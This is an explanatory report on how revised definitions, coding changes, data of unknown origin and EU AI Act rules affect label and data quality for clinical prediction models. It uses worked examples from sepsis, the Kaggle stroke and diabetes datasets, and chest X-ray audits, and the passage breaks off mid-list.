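Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied the Sepsis-3 definition with the original SOFA score and with SOFA-2 to 74,615 patients from American and Dutch databases. Of these patients, 3.5% met the definition only with the original score and 6.8% only with SOFA-2, so 10.4% of the labels differed. The share of patients with sepsis rose only from 48.7% to 52.0%, because the changes partly cancelled out.

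The hour of diagnosis also changed for 39% of the patients who had sepsis under both versions. That time is part of the label for a model that warns of sepsis before it starts. Counting both kinds of change, about 28% of all patients had a different label.

Zhu and colleagues also trained models to predict death in intensive care from each version of the score. On hospitals outside the training data, the AUC was 0.743 with SOFA-2 and 0.720 with the original, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because both models predicted death in the same patients, the comparison shows only that the two scores are about equally useful as inputs. For a model that predicts sepsis itself, switching scores would change a tenth of the labels. Zhu and colleagues recommend calculating both scores until experts agree on new sepsis criteria.

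### Diagnosis codes after October 2015

Many datasets take their labels from the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. These labels can disagree even when no definition has been revised. In *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments*, 507 patients met at least one of two code-based definitions of sepsis, but only 55 met both.

On 1 October 2015, the United States replaced its list of diagnosis codes, ICD-9-CM, with ICD-10-CM, which has nearly five times as many codes. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, studied insurance claims for more than 18 million people under 65 and found that 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes in the first month.

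Researchers usually group codes into broader categories. In a grouping from the US health department, 20 of 127 categories rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Category | People with the diagnosis in September 2015, per 10,000 | Change at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | +131.5% |
| Unstable angina and similar conditions | 2.85 | −31.6% |
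| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.52 | +92.4% |
| Diabetes without complications | 116.77 | −19.1% |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | 5.17 | −54.5% |

The apparent rise in heart attacks occurred because the health department began counting a type called non-STEMI in its heart attack category in 2015. Under a second widely used grouping, which had always included non-STEMI, there was no meaningful change. For diabetes, complicated cases rose by about 25 per 10,000 people while uncomplicated cases fell by about 22, so most of the "new" complications were probably existing patients in a different category.

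The breaks were smaller in some other data. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* describes changes among hospital patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, ranging from −8.9% for irregular heart rhythms to +10.9% for psychoses. Very broad categories are safer still. In Ellis and colleagues' study, none of the World Health Organization's chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, changed by 20% or more.

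### Errors from mapping tables

Developers who want to combine data from before and after the switch can translate the codes with a mapping table, but only 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one match. At least a third have no clear counterpart, according to *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10 in VA patients FY2014–2016*.

A single new code can combine two old ones. Under ICD-9-CM, a patient with diabetes and low blood sugar could have a separate code for each. ICD-10-CM has one code for the combination, and the health department's grouping treats it as a complication of diabetes. A table that translates one code at a time would leave the patient with two ICD-9-CM codes in the category without complications.

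Other details can't be translated at all. The old pregnancy codes distinguished the periods before, during and after delivery. The new system dropped this distinction and added codes for the week of pregnancy, which can't be determined from an old code.

Some new codes, such as those for diabetes caused by drugs, have no predecessor, so their absence from a 2014 record is not evidence that the patient didn't have the condition. Even in a 2016 record, their absence is weak evidence, because staff were slow to adopt some of the new codes. For example, staff rarely used several codes for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, until 2017.

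### A new record system in Boston

A software change can make a model's inputs obsolete while its labels remain valid. In 2008, a Boston hospital replaced the record system in its intensive care units, and the code for heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. The hospital's records form MIMIC-III, a public database that researchers have used for many prediction models.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, tested how this affected models that predict death in intensive care from a patient's first 24 hours. The public version of MIMIC-III hides the year of treatment, so they needed special permission to use that information. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients. They did this once with the 181 original items and once after clinical experts had grouped the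 items into 68 concepts, such as heart rate or blood glucose. The table shows the largest fall in AUC from the first test year to any later one.

| Model | Original items | Clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that handles missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

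The grouping recovered most of the loss for every model except the LSTM. Grouping the items automatically by name helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models.

A random split of the patients would have hidden much of the problem. With the original items, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on a random split but averaged only 0.76 on later years. With clinical concepts, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.85.

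These results are from one hospital, and the models are now old. Newer studies can avoid this break by using the successor database, MIMIC-IV, which starts in 2008, but they face the same problem when they combine data from different hospitals. Zhu and colleagues had to standardise variables and units across three databases before calculating any scores. Their SOFA-2 model, which used organ scores instead of raw items, had an AUC of 0.736 in cross-validation on data from Boston and Amsterdam and 0.743 on a database covering 208 other hospitals. The similar AUCs are consistent with Nestor and colleagues' finding that clinical concepts carry over well, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test raw items for comparison.

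### Measuring a changeover

Currency formulas based on a steady decline don't fit a sudden change. Three simple quantities describe it better:

- **Superseded share:** labels that follow an old definition ÷ all labels
- **Flip rate:** labels that change on relabelling ÷ all labels that someone has redone
- **Break:** the jump in the recorded rate at the changeover ÷ the rate just before it

The break needs some care, because a rate may already have been rising or may vary with the seasons. Ellis and colleagues fitted a regression of roughly this form to the monthly rates:

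rate = a + b × t + c × A + d × A × (t − T) + seasonal effect

Here t is the month, T is the month of the changeover, and A is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The break is c divided by the rate in the last month before the changeover, and d shows whether the trend changed too.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with infections, and it switched from the Sepsis-2 definition to Sepsis-3 partway through the period they cover. Suppose also that there was no trend or seasonal pattern.

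| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 400 |
| Original label is "sepsis" | 300 (50%) | 240 (60%) |
| Patients whose records allow relabelling | 500 | not needed |
| Original label is "sepsis" among these 500 | 250 (50%) | not needed |
| Change from "sepsis" to "no sepsis" | 40 | not needed |
| Change from "no sepsis" to "sepsis" | 85 | not needed |

The superseded share is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%. The flip rate is (40 + 85) ÷ 500 = 25%. The break is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = +20%.

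Relabelling the 500 patients under the new definition raises the number of sepsis cases from 250 (50%) to 295 (59%). This is close to the 60% after the switch, so the new definition accounts for nearly the whole jump. Relabelling changed 25% of the labels, but the share of cases rose by only 9 percentage points because some patients gained the sepsis label and others lost it. A small jump in the share of cases therefore doesn't show that the old labels are still usable.

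### When relabelling is impossible or unwise

A dataset can be relabelled only if it contains the measurements the new definition uses. A full SOFA score requires platelets, creatinine, bilirubin and arterial oxygen. A dataset with only temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell counts is enough for the SIRS rule but not for Sepsis-3.

Software may produce a new label even when measurements are missing. Zhu and colleagues followed the usual practice of giving an organ zero points if there was no measurement for it. If nobody had tested the invented patient's creatinine, the score would have been 1 instead of 3 and the label "no sepsis". Developers should therefore report how many patients lacked the necessary values, and calculate the flip rate only for patients who had them.

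Substituting other data for missing test results also introduces errors. In one of Zhu and colleagues' databases, only 22 of 208 hospitals had electronic results for bacterial cultures, which researchers normally use to identify suspected infections, so the team used diagnosis codes and antibiotic prescriptions instead. When they tested this method on the Boston data, about 12% of the sepsis cases it found did not meet the standard definition, which is about as large as the effect of the new SOFA score.

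Even when relabelling is possible, the newest definition may not suit the hospital that will use the model. Some doctors objected to Sepsis-3, including Carneiro, Póvoa and Gomes (2017) in *Dear Sepsis-3, we are sorry to say that we don't like you*. Suppose a model predicts Sepsis-3 perfectly, but the emergency department in the study above still treats patients according to Sepsis-2. The model would flag 80 of the 193 patients whom the staff don't consider septic, a false alarm rate of 41%, and miss 29 of the 288 whom they do. The staff would reasonably consider it a poor model. Schwabe and colleagues note that the same applies to coding standards.

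If the hospital plans to switch definitions, developers can keep labels under both the old and the new one, and store the definition and its date with each label. They can then retrain the model when the hospital switches.

### Test questions and guidelines

Answer keys become outdated in the same way. Suppose an exam question describes an adult with pneumonia, a temperature of 38.5 °C, a pulse of 110 and normal organ function, and asks whether this is sepsis. "Yes" was correct in 2015 but has been wrong since February 2016. Scoring with the old key would now favour a model trained mainly on older textbooks.

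It is harder to tell how many medical benchmark questions have outdated answers. Some MedCalc-Bench answers depend on the edition of a guideline, but Nananukul and Kejriwal counted suspect answer keys without separating outdated keys from wrong or ambiguous ones.

Treatment guidelines change often enough that labels based on them can become outdated. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) contains 129 statements on treating adults, 46 of them on topics that earlier editions did not address. The other 83 revisit old topics, and any revised recommendation among them could invalidate an answer key based on an earlier edition.

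Benchmark creators could record the guideline and edition behind each answer so that they can find the questions affected by an update. They could then calculate a superseded share and a flip rate for the answer key, as for patient labels. Some questions could keep their old answers if their wording specified which criteria to use. For example, adding "according to the criteria in use in 2015" to the pneumonia question would make its old answer correct again.

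## Data of unknown origin: the Kaggle stroke and diabetes datasets

A developer who wants to update an old label has to know which definition was used to assign it, and when. For two popular public datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, nobody has been able to find out who the patients were or whether they existed. Researchers have still published 125 prediction models based on these datasets.

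### Two tables without a source

Both datasets are on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share data and compete to build the best models. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes how Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, came across them while looking for data for research on clinical prediction models. Gibson wondered where Kaggle's health datasets had come from but found no information.

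Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, then checked the two datasets against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, and found that neither dataset met any of them. The items include the source of the data, the date and setting of collection, any preprocessing or quality checks, the outcome, and the handling of missing values, according to *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, an episode of the Code & Cure podcast about the study.

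The stroke dataset has 5,110 rows and 12 columns. The notebook *Stroke Prediction* displays the first row, which describes a 67-year-old man with heart disease who has been married, works in the private sector, lives in an urban area and used to smoke. His body mass index is 36.6, his average glucose is 228.69, and the "stroke" column contains a 1.

DataHub's *Stroke prediction dataset* defines the glucose column only as the average level in blood. The unit must be milligrams per decilitre, because nobody could survive a level of 228.69 in the other common unit, millimoles per litre. But a reader can't work out how many readings went into the average, or whether staff took them before or after the stroke. A stroke can raise blood glucose, so a model trained on readings taken after the stroke would treat an effect of stroke as a warning sign.

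### What the values show

The diabetes dataset has 100,000 records. It includes blood glucose at one moment and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. Code & Cure's account of the study lists several oddities:

- Glucose and HbA1c each take only 18 different values.
- The two are only weakly associated with each other and with body mass index.
- Almost no values are missing.

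Retraction Watch adds that the datasets contain thousands of duplicated patient observations.

Some of these clues are stronger than others. Duplicates occur partly because the columns have few distinct values. Two columns with 18 values each allow only 324 combinations, so about 309 records share each combination on average, and some of those could match on everything else by chance. Missing values may be rare because someone deleted incomplete records or filled the gaps. The uploader of Baselight's *Brain Stroke Prediction Dataset*, a version of another stroke dataset, reports estimating its missing values by regression.

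The 18 values are harder to explain, because laboratories usually report HbA1c to one decimal place, which allows 100 different results between 4.0 and 13.9 alone. The weak association is probably the most suspicious finding, because people with high glucose should tend to have high HbA1c. A program that generated each column separately would produce this pattern.

The abstract of the study's February preprint called the datasets "likely to be simulated or fabricated" (quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Friday Roundup*, 2026), but the final abstract in BMC Medicine says only that their authenticity could not be verified. The milder wording is easier to defend and is enough to rule out clinical use.

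### Why passing a check proves little

If someone shuffles each column of a genuine table separately, the rows no longer describe real people. But every column keeps its average, range, number of distinct values and share of missing values, so the table still passes any check that examines one column at a time.

A check on pairs of columns would catch the shuffling, because the correlations would disappear. But a forger who knows the expected correlation ρ can easily reproduce it. If x and z are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

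y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) × z

has a correlation of ρ with x. Software that learns from a real dataset can imitate many such relationships at once.

A check's usefulness depends on how often fabricated data pass it. Suppose that 90% of genuine datasets and 60% of fabricated ones pass, and that a developer initially thinks a dataset is equally likely to be genuine or fabricated. Passing raises the probability that it is genuine from 50% to only 60%, while failing lowers it to 20%. If better fabrication software raises the pass rate for fabricated datasets to 90%, the probability stays at 50% whether the dataset passes or fails.

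A failed check doesn't prove fabrication either. PTB-XL lists some patients' ages as 300, which is less plausible than anything in the diabetes table, but its creators documented that 300 stands for very old patients. Nobody has given a similar explanation for the 18 glucose values.

Data can also pass an automated check by accident. A search for duplicate rows in the stroke table finds none, but each row has its own identification number, so the search would miss records that match in every other column. Identification numbers may have hidden duplicates in PTB-XL in the same way.

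### Scoring the stroke dataset

The stroke table has 201 empty cells out of 61,320, all in the body mass index column. Its completeness, the share of cells with a value, is 99.7%, far above the roughly 63% for PTB-XL's metadata, and 96.1% of its records have no empty cells. The true completeness figures are lower, because these count the entry "Unknown" in the smoking column as a value.

The other three dimensions can't be scored.

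| Dimension | Result | Facts needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.7% of cells | Which codes mean "unknown", and whether anyone deleted records or filled gaps |
| Accuracy of measured values | No score | The unit and method of measurement, and a reference or repeated measurement for the same patients |
| Label accuracy | No score | Who recorded the stroke, when and on what evidence, with access to scans or notes for an audit |
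| Currency | No score | When and where staff took the measurements and made the diagnosis |

Even completeness is only partly meaningful without provenance. Filling the 201 gaps with estimates, or deleting the 201 patients, would raise the completeness score to 100% without any new measurements.

If someone invented the patients in these datasets, their records have no true values to compare against, so errors are undefined. For measuring accuracy, that would be a worse problem than a missing reference standard.

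Confident learning, which uses a model's predictions to find suspect labels, would still return an estimate of label noise for this table, since it requires only features and labels. But its output wouldn't show whether a flagged row came from a misdiagnosed patient or was made up of random numbers.

Only the minimum age of the data is known. A paper from May 2024 used the table, so any real measurements in it are at least two and a half years old in December 2026. With the 22-year half-life that Becker and colleagues assumed for PTB-XL, the currency score is at most 0.92.

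An overall score that skipped the blanks would be 99.7%. Traceability shouldn't be a term in a weighted average, because most of the other terms can't be calculated without some provenance, though the 2024 METRIC framework treats it as one property among many.

A few sentences are enough to describe where a dataset came from. *Machine learning–based prediction of in-hospital deep vein thrombosis* uses a public stroke dataset from four named hospitals in Chongqing, China. The hospitals enrolled consecutive patients between June 2017 and July 2023, and the paper gives the eligibility and exclusion criteria. This information lets a developer calculate how old the data are, judge which patients they represent and ask the hospitals for evidence, though it doesn't guarantee that the values are correct.

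A dataset whose origin is only partly documented can still support narrower uses. *A Compensatory-Topology and Relay-Gating Graph Network for multimodal stroke rehabilitation assessment* uses recordings of 128 people doing exercises, with scores from clinicians. The public files don't explain how the clinicians assigned the scores, so the researchers treat the data as a benchmark for comparing methods and not as a fully described group of patients.

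### How far the models spread

The preprint counted 124 papers with models based on the two Kaggle datasets, and the article in BMC Medicine counts 125. The papers' first authors work in 32 countries. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cites another model.

The evidence of clinical use seems to come mostly from the papers themselves. Retraction Watch describes one paper that reported a plan to use its model at a hospital in Indonesia, another that claimed its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors were introducing their model at a local heart clinic. These statements don't show how many patients received a prediction or whether it changed their treatment.

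The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that researchers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools. Two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online in mid-2026.

The models also appear in 86 review articles, where the origin of the data is harder to see. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at QUT and co-author of the study, calls this a laundering effect. In one review, *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, ten of the included articles used data from Kaggle and three used electronic health records. The ten may not all have used the same dataset.

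### The defence that everyone uses the data

When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns about one stroke paper online, its corresponding author replied that the dataset was "a commonly accepted resource" and listed 25 other articles that had used it. In *Unlocking stroke prediction*, Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues had similarly explained that they needed no ethical approval because the stroke table was a "well-known secondary dataset". In their data availability statement, they link to the stroke table but call it the PIMA Indians diabetes dataset, which is a different collection.

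A dataset's popularity is poor evidence of its quality, because papers that analyse the same data don't independently check it. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, records reuse of the same data separately so that repeated tests on one dataset don't count as independent replication. Papers that use the stroke dataset give different sources for it. Two mention clinics in Bangladesh, while others name the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers, or health records from the consultancy McKinsey.

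A better defence is that researchers can compare algorithms without data from real patients. Kaggle took a similar position when it told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are legitimate for benchmarking and development, but not as primary evidence for medical decisions. One of the two datasets carries a notice restricting it to educational use.

The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations, so most of them went beyond comparing algorithms. Even a pure comparison has limited value if the data are synthetic, because the top-scoring algorithm may just be the one that best fits the program that generated the data.

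### Retractions and a copyright complaint

The journal Scientific Reports retracted one of the stroke papers on 13 April 2026. In *Retraction Note* (Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the editors explain that the authors could provide no further information about the origin or accuracy of the data. All the authors disagreed with the decision. The journal retracted a second stroke paper on 26 May for much the same reason, and its authors also disagreed (*Retraction Note*, Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, 2026). By 10 July, QUT (2026) had counted seven retractions among the 125 articles.

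Gibson and colleagues recommended that Kaggle remove both tables. Kaggle replied that they didn't violate its terms of service.

In the summer of 2026 Kaggle removed a different stroke dataset, a collection of 1,024 photographs of drooping faces. The blogger Smut Clyde (2026) recounts in *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* that its creator had gathered the pictures from Google Images for an experiment in image generation. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke, and some showed celebrities such as Sylvester Stallone.

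Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle didn't remove it. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that a copyright complaint succeeded. Barnett had traced four of the photographs to an article in the Journal of the Canadian Dental Association and alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle. The dataset's page now shows an error message, so a researcher who follows an old link won't learn that most of the diagnoses were unconfirmed. On 29 June, before the removal, Scientific Reports retracted a paper based on the photographs.

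The stroke table was still online after the photographs had gone, and researchers were still using it. In early July, one group justified its choice in a new preprint by describing the table as "widely adopted" in more than 100 articles. The group took that figure from Gibson and colleagues, who had counted the articles to warn against the data.

Barnett's team now plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets. The researchers examined the stroke and diabetes datasets because they looked suspicious, so nobody can estimate how common the problem is until the audit is done.

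Misuse is easier to correct when a dataset has a known owner. *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (Wolsink, 2026) describes three papers that tested models for detecting lies from brain recordings. One of the two datasets they used was Wolsink's, which contains no brain recordings. A public comment led to a retraction decision in three days.

Researchers can also check where their data came from before they publish. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* used retinal photographs pooled from three datasets. The researchers audited the origin of the images, and when the collection failed the audit, they rebuilt it, retrained their models and reported both sets of results. Researchers who can't trace the origin of their data can at least disclose that. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*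 states that its 1,000 records may be real, partly synthetic or entirely synthetic, and uses them only as a benchmark for methods.

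## Data quality as a legal duty: the EU AI Act and the European Health Data Space

Researchers could publish models based on the Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables without showing where the data came from. Companies that sell AI medical devices in the European Union will face a stricter rule under Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and will have to examine their data for errors, gaps and bias. The rule is due to apply to most such devices from August 2028.

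### What Article 10 requires

The central rule, in paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data for training, validation (tuning a model during development) and testing to be relevant to the intended purpose and "sufficiently representative". The data must also be complete and free of errors for that purpose "to the best extent possible". An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the same wording to labels, so a wrong diagnosis used as a label is an error in the same sense as a wrong blood pressure reading.

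Paragraph 2 lists what the provider, usually the manufacturer, must do. According to the text on activeMind.legal, the provider must state what the data are supposed to measure and represent, judge whether there are enough suitable data, identify shortcomings that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them. The list also covers the origin of the data, a requirement that would rule out the Kaggle tables, and preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and updating.

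Stating assumptions can expose a problem. For example, a manufacturer that uses pulse oximeter readings would have to write down that they represent arterial oxygen. The obvious next step is to check whether they do so equally well for all patients.

The qualification "to the best extent possible" was added late in the drafting. The Commission's 2021 proposal required datasets to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that PTB-XL and the chest X-ray collections would not have met. Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act* quotes another draft that required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors". The final wording is more demanding than that draft, because a company that found thousands of wrong labels and corrected none would have vetted its data but not made them as free of errors as possible.

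*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left these quality criteria unchanged. For AI systems that developers build without training a model, such as those based on hand-written rules, the criteria apply only to the test data.

The Omnibus also rewrote the rules on using sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Providers may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't serve the purpose, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. An auditor might then be unable to recalculate a device's error for each group, so the provider needs to keep detailed results.

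### Which medical devices it covers, and from when

A medical device falls under Article 10 if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and an outside body must assess the device before sale. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as certain devices in Class I (the lowest risk class), may be exempt, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. (IVDs are in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.) A feature that only makes a device more convenient or efficient isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health.

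The Omnibus postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For medical devices, the rules will now apply a year after the Act was originally due to apply in full.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product law |
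| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that may limit some requirements where product law gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules, including Article 10, apply to medical devices and other regulated products |

IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* points out that a medical device can also fall under Annex III, so some devices may have to comply earlier. Others may face a lighter version of Article 10, which is among the requirements the Commission can limit by August 2027. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection.

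Devices already on the market in August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the manufacturer sold the first unit of that device model. Software first sold in July 2028 could remain on sale for years without meeting Article 10, while its training data grow older. If retraining on newer data counts as a significant change, the exemption also gives manufacturers a reason not to retrain.

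### Medical devices may still leave the Act

The 2028 date may not hold for medical devices. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move the two EU medical device regulations from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Article 10 doesn't apply directly to products in Section B, and sector-specific law has to supply corresponding rules. Machinery moved to Section B, but medical devices stayed in Section A. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* attributes this to the Council, which represents the member states and wanted the Act and the device regulations to apply in parallel.

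A separate reform, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would simplify the device regulations and change the list in Annex I. Al-Faruque reports in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (2026) that experts think it could delay the AI Act for medical software. The proposal would also revise how the EU classifies such software, and this could change which devices need an outside assessment and so fall under Article 10. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned of a "sector exit" (*Sektor-Exit*) in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

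The industry association MedTech Europe favours the move. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company whose software detects cancer in tissue images. The company must already demonstrate clinical validity under the device rules, so MedTech Europe argues that a separate AI assessment would repeat that work without making patients safer. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that devices in Section B would still be called "high-risk" but would lose the meaningful obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap.

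Whether clinical validation can replace a check of the data depends on the reference standard. In the skin cancer experiment, testing revealed the damage from wrong training labels only when the test labels came from biopsies. MedTech Europe's argument is therefore reasonable for a device tested against an independent reference standard, but weak for one whose test labels came from the same source as its training labels.

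### Evidence for each phrase

Becker and colleagues designed the METRIC framework's dimensions to match the Act's terms, but the Act does not specify any metrics. The table lists evidence a manufacturer could offer for each term.

| Phrase | Possible evidence | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A definition of the label, compared with the condition the device should detect | Is a substitute, such as a billing code, close enough? |
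| Sufficiently representative | Number and share of patients in each group, compared with the intended patients | How many patients are sufficient? |
| Free of errors, for measurements | Mean error and standard deviation by patient group and range of values | How large an error matters in treatment? |
| Free of errors, for labels | Positive predictive value and sensitivity from an expert audit, with confidence intervals | Do the experts share the same mistakes? |
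| Complete | Share of the necessary values available when the model makes its prediction | Which patients are missing altogether? |
| To the best extent possible | Errors left after each correction, and the work needed to remove more | How much work is enough? |

Even a flawless audit of a sample can't show that all the labels are free of errors, and a proxy such as entropy is even weaker evidence.

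The Act's requirements that data be "complete" and "sufficiently representative" can conflict, because deleting records with gaps changes the mix of patients. A literal reading of the Act favours keeping incomplete records, because the qualifier "to the best extent possible" applies to completeness but not to representativeness.

Developers also need to define completeness before they can use it as evidence, as the Columbia team's four rules showed. Becker and colleagues advise developers to record why they chose each metric, which settings and thresholds they used and how often they will repeat the check. An assessor could then see whether a company had chosen the definition that made its data look most complete.

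### No threshold, no formula and no age limit

Article 10 sets no minimum score or formula for data quality, and it doesn't require data to be current. Paragraph 2 lists updating only as one of the preparation steps that a provider has to manage.

A duty to use current data can still follow indirectly, because data must be relevant and suit the intended purpose. Under paragraph 4, they must also reflect the setting in which the device will operate, as far as the purpose requires. For example, if a hospital correctly labelled its patients under the old sepsis definition, those labels are hardly relevant to a device that should detect sepsis as doctors define it today.

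The AI Act doesn't mention currency, so a manufacturer could easily overlook it, or leave it out of the documentation if the result would be unfavourable. An age limit would have been a poor substitute for a currency requirement, since old ECGs may stay useful long after hospital orders of the same age are out of date.

### Standards and the health data label

Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. Under the Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirement that the standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on companies' quality management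 systems, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

Manufacturers therefore have no harmonised standard for Article 10. They can use an international standard for measuring data quality, such as ISO/IEC 5259-2, but following it doesn't give them the legal presumption of conformity. They still have to persuade the notified body, which assesses the device before sale, that the measures and results suit the device's purpose.

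The European Health Data Space Regulation, a separate EU law, instead uses a data quality and utility label for datasets. The QUANTUM project is working on how to score it. A label could save developers much of the work of finding out what a dataset contains, but a good score can't prove compliance with Article 10 of the AI Act, because compliance depends on the data's quality for one intended purpose. In an audit of one chest X-ray collection, for example, the image labels for pneumothorax were much more reliable than those for an enlarged heart, so a single score for the whole collection would mislead developers of devices for either condition.

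### Should the law set fixed thresholds?

A fixed threshold would make the rule easier to enforce. Without one, two notified bodies could reach opposite decisions about the same dataset, and a manufacturer can't know in advance how many labels it needs to correct. According to the Omnibus, member states may interpret the rules differently if standards and guidance don't arrive in time. Even with the postponement, manufacturers don't know what an assessor will accept. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only bought time.

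The main objection to a fixed legal threshold is that the same accuracy can be good enough for one use and not for another. Suppose the law required 95% of labels to be correct, and 40 of 1,000 X-rays show a certain finding. Software that labels every image negative would pass with 96% accuracy while missing all 40 cases. If another program found 38 of them but wrongly marked 60 other images, it would fail at 93.8%, even though it would be far more useful for choosing images for a radiologist to review.

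Companies could also meet a threshold without improving their data, for example by filling gaps with guesses. Even the Kaggle stroke table would pass almost any completeness threshold.

Numerical limits are more practical for a single type of device, as in the FDA's draft guidance for pulse oximeters, because all oximeters estimate the same quantity and share a reference standard, arterial blood. But Martin and colleagues argue that the draft's limit on skin-tone bias is too loose, and their criticism shows that a mediocre device can also gain official approval by meeting a fixed limit.

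For most AI devices, it would be better to standardise the measurement than the passing score. A standard could require a random audit of positive and negative labels, with confidence intervals and separate results for each patient group. The manufacturer would set its own threshold before the audit and justify it by the harm that errors could cause. This would make results comparable, but a notified body would still need enough clinical expertise to reject a threshold that is too lenient.

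### Justifying a dataset with known label errors

Suppose a manufacturer is developing software that emergency departments will use to detect fluid around the lungs. The training data contain 100,000 X-rays, each from a different patient, with labels that a program extracted from radiology reports. Of these labels, 10,000 are positive and 90,000 are negative. Radiologists check a random sample of the positive labels and a random sample of the negative ones against the images.

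| Label | Checked | Wrong | Error rate (95% confidence interval) | Estimated errors in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 400 | 60 | 15% (12% to 19%) | 1,500 |
| Negative | 1,000 | 20 | 2% (1.3% to 3.1%) | 1,800 |

About 96.7% of the labels are correct, but missed findings are more common in X-rays taken at the bedside. Of the 20 missed findings, 14 are among the 300 negative X-rays in the sample that staff took there with a portable machine. The error rate is 4.7% for those images and 0.9% for the other 700 negative X-rays. A model could learn to overlook fluid in patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room.

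The manufacturer then estimates what it would take to correct the labels, at one minute per image.

| Images to recheck | Reading time | Errors corrected | Minutes per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with positive labels | 167 hours | 1,500 | 7 |
| 27,000 portable X-rays with negative labels | 450 hours | 1,260 | 21 |
| 63,000 other X-rays with negative labels | 1,050 hours | 540 | 117 |

It rechecks the first two groups, which should remove 84% of the errors and leave about 540 missed findings. Because that estimate rests on only six errors in the audit, the true number could be between about 250 and 1,170. The radiologists will also make some mistakes.

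The manufacturer needs test labels from a better source to find out whether the remaining errors matter. Three radiologists label every test image independently and settle their differences by adjudication. Before the test, the manufacturer decides that the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity on portable X-rays must be at least 85%. The test set contains 300 portable X-rays that show fluid. A model trained on the original labels finds 252 (84%, confidence interval 79% to 88%) and fails. The model retrained after the recheck finds 273 (91%, confidence interval 87% to 94%) and passes.

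The manufacturer's documentation could then contain five entries:

1. **Purpose and assumption:** The device detects fluid around the lungs in emergency patients, and the training labels assume that radiology reports mention it.
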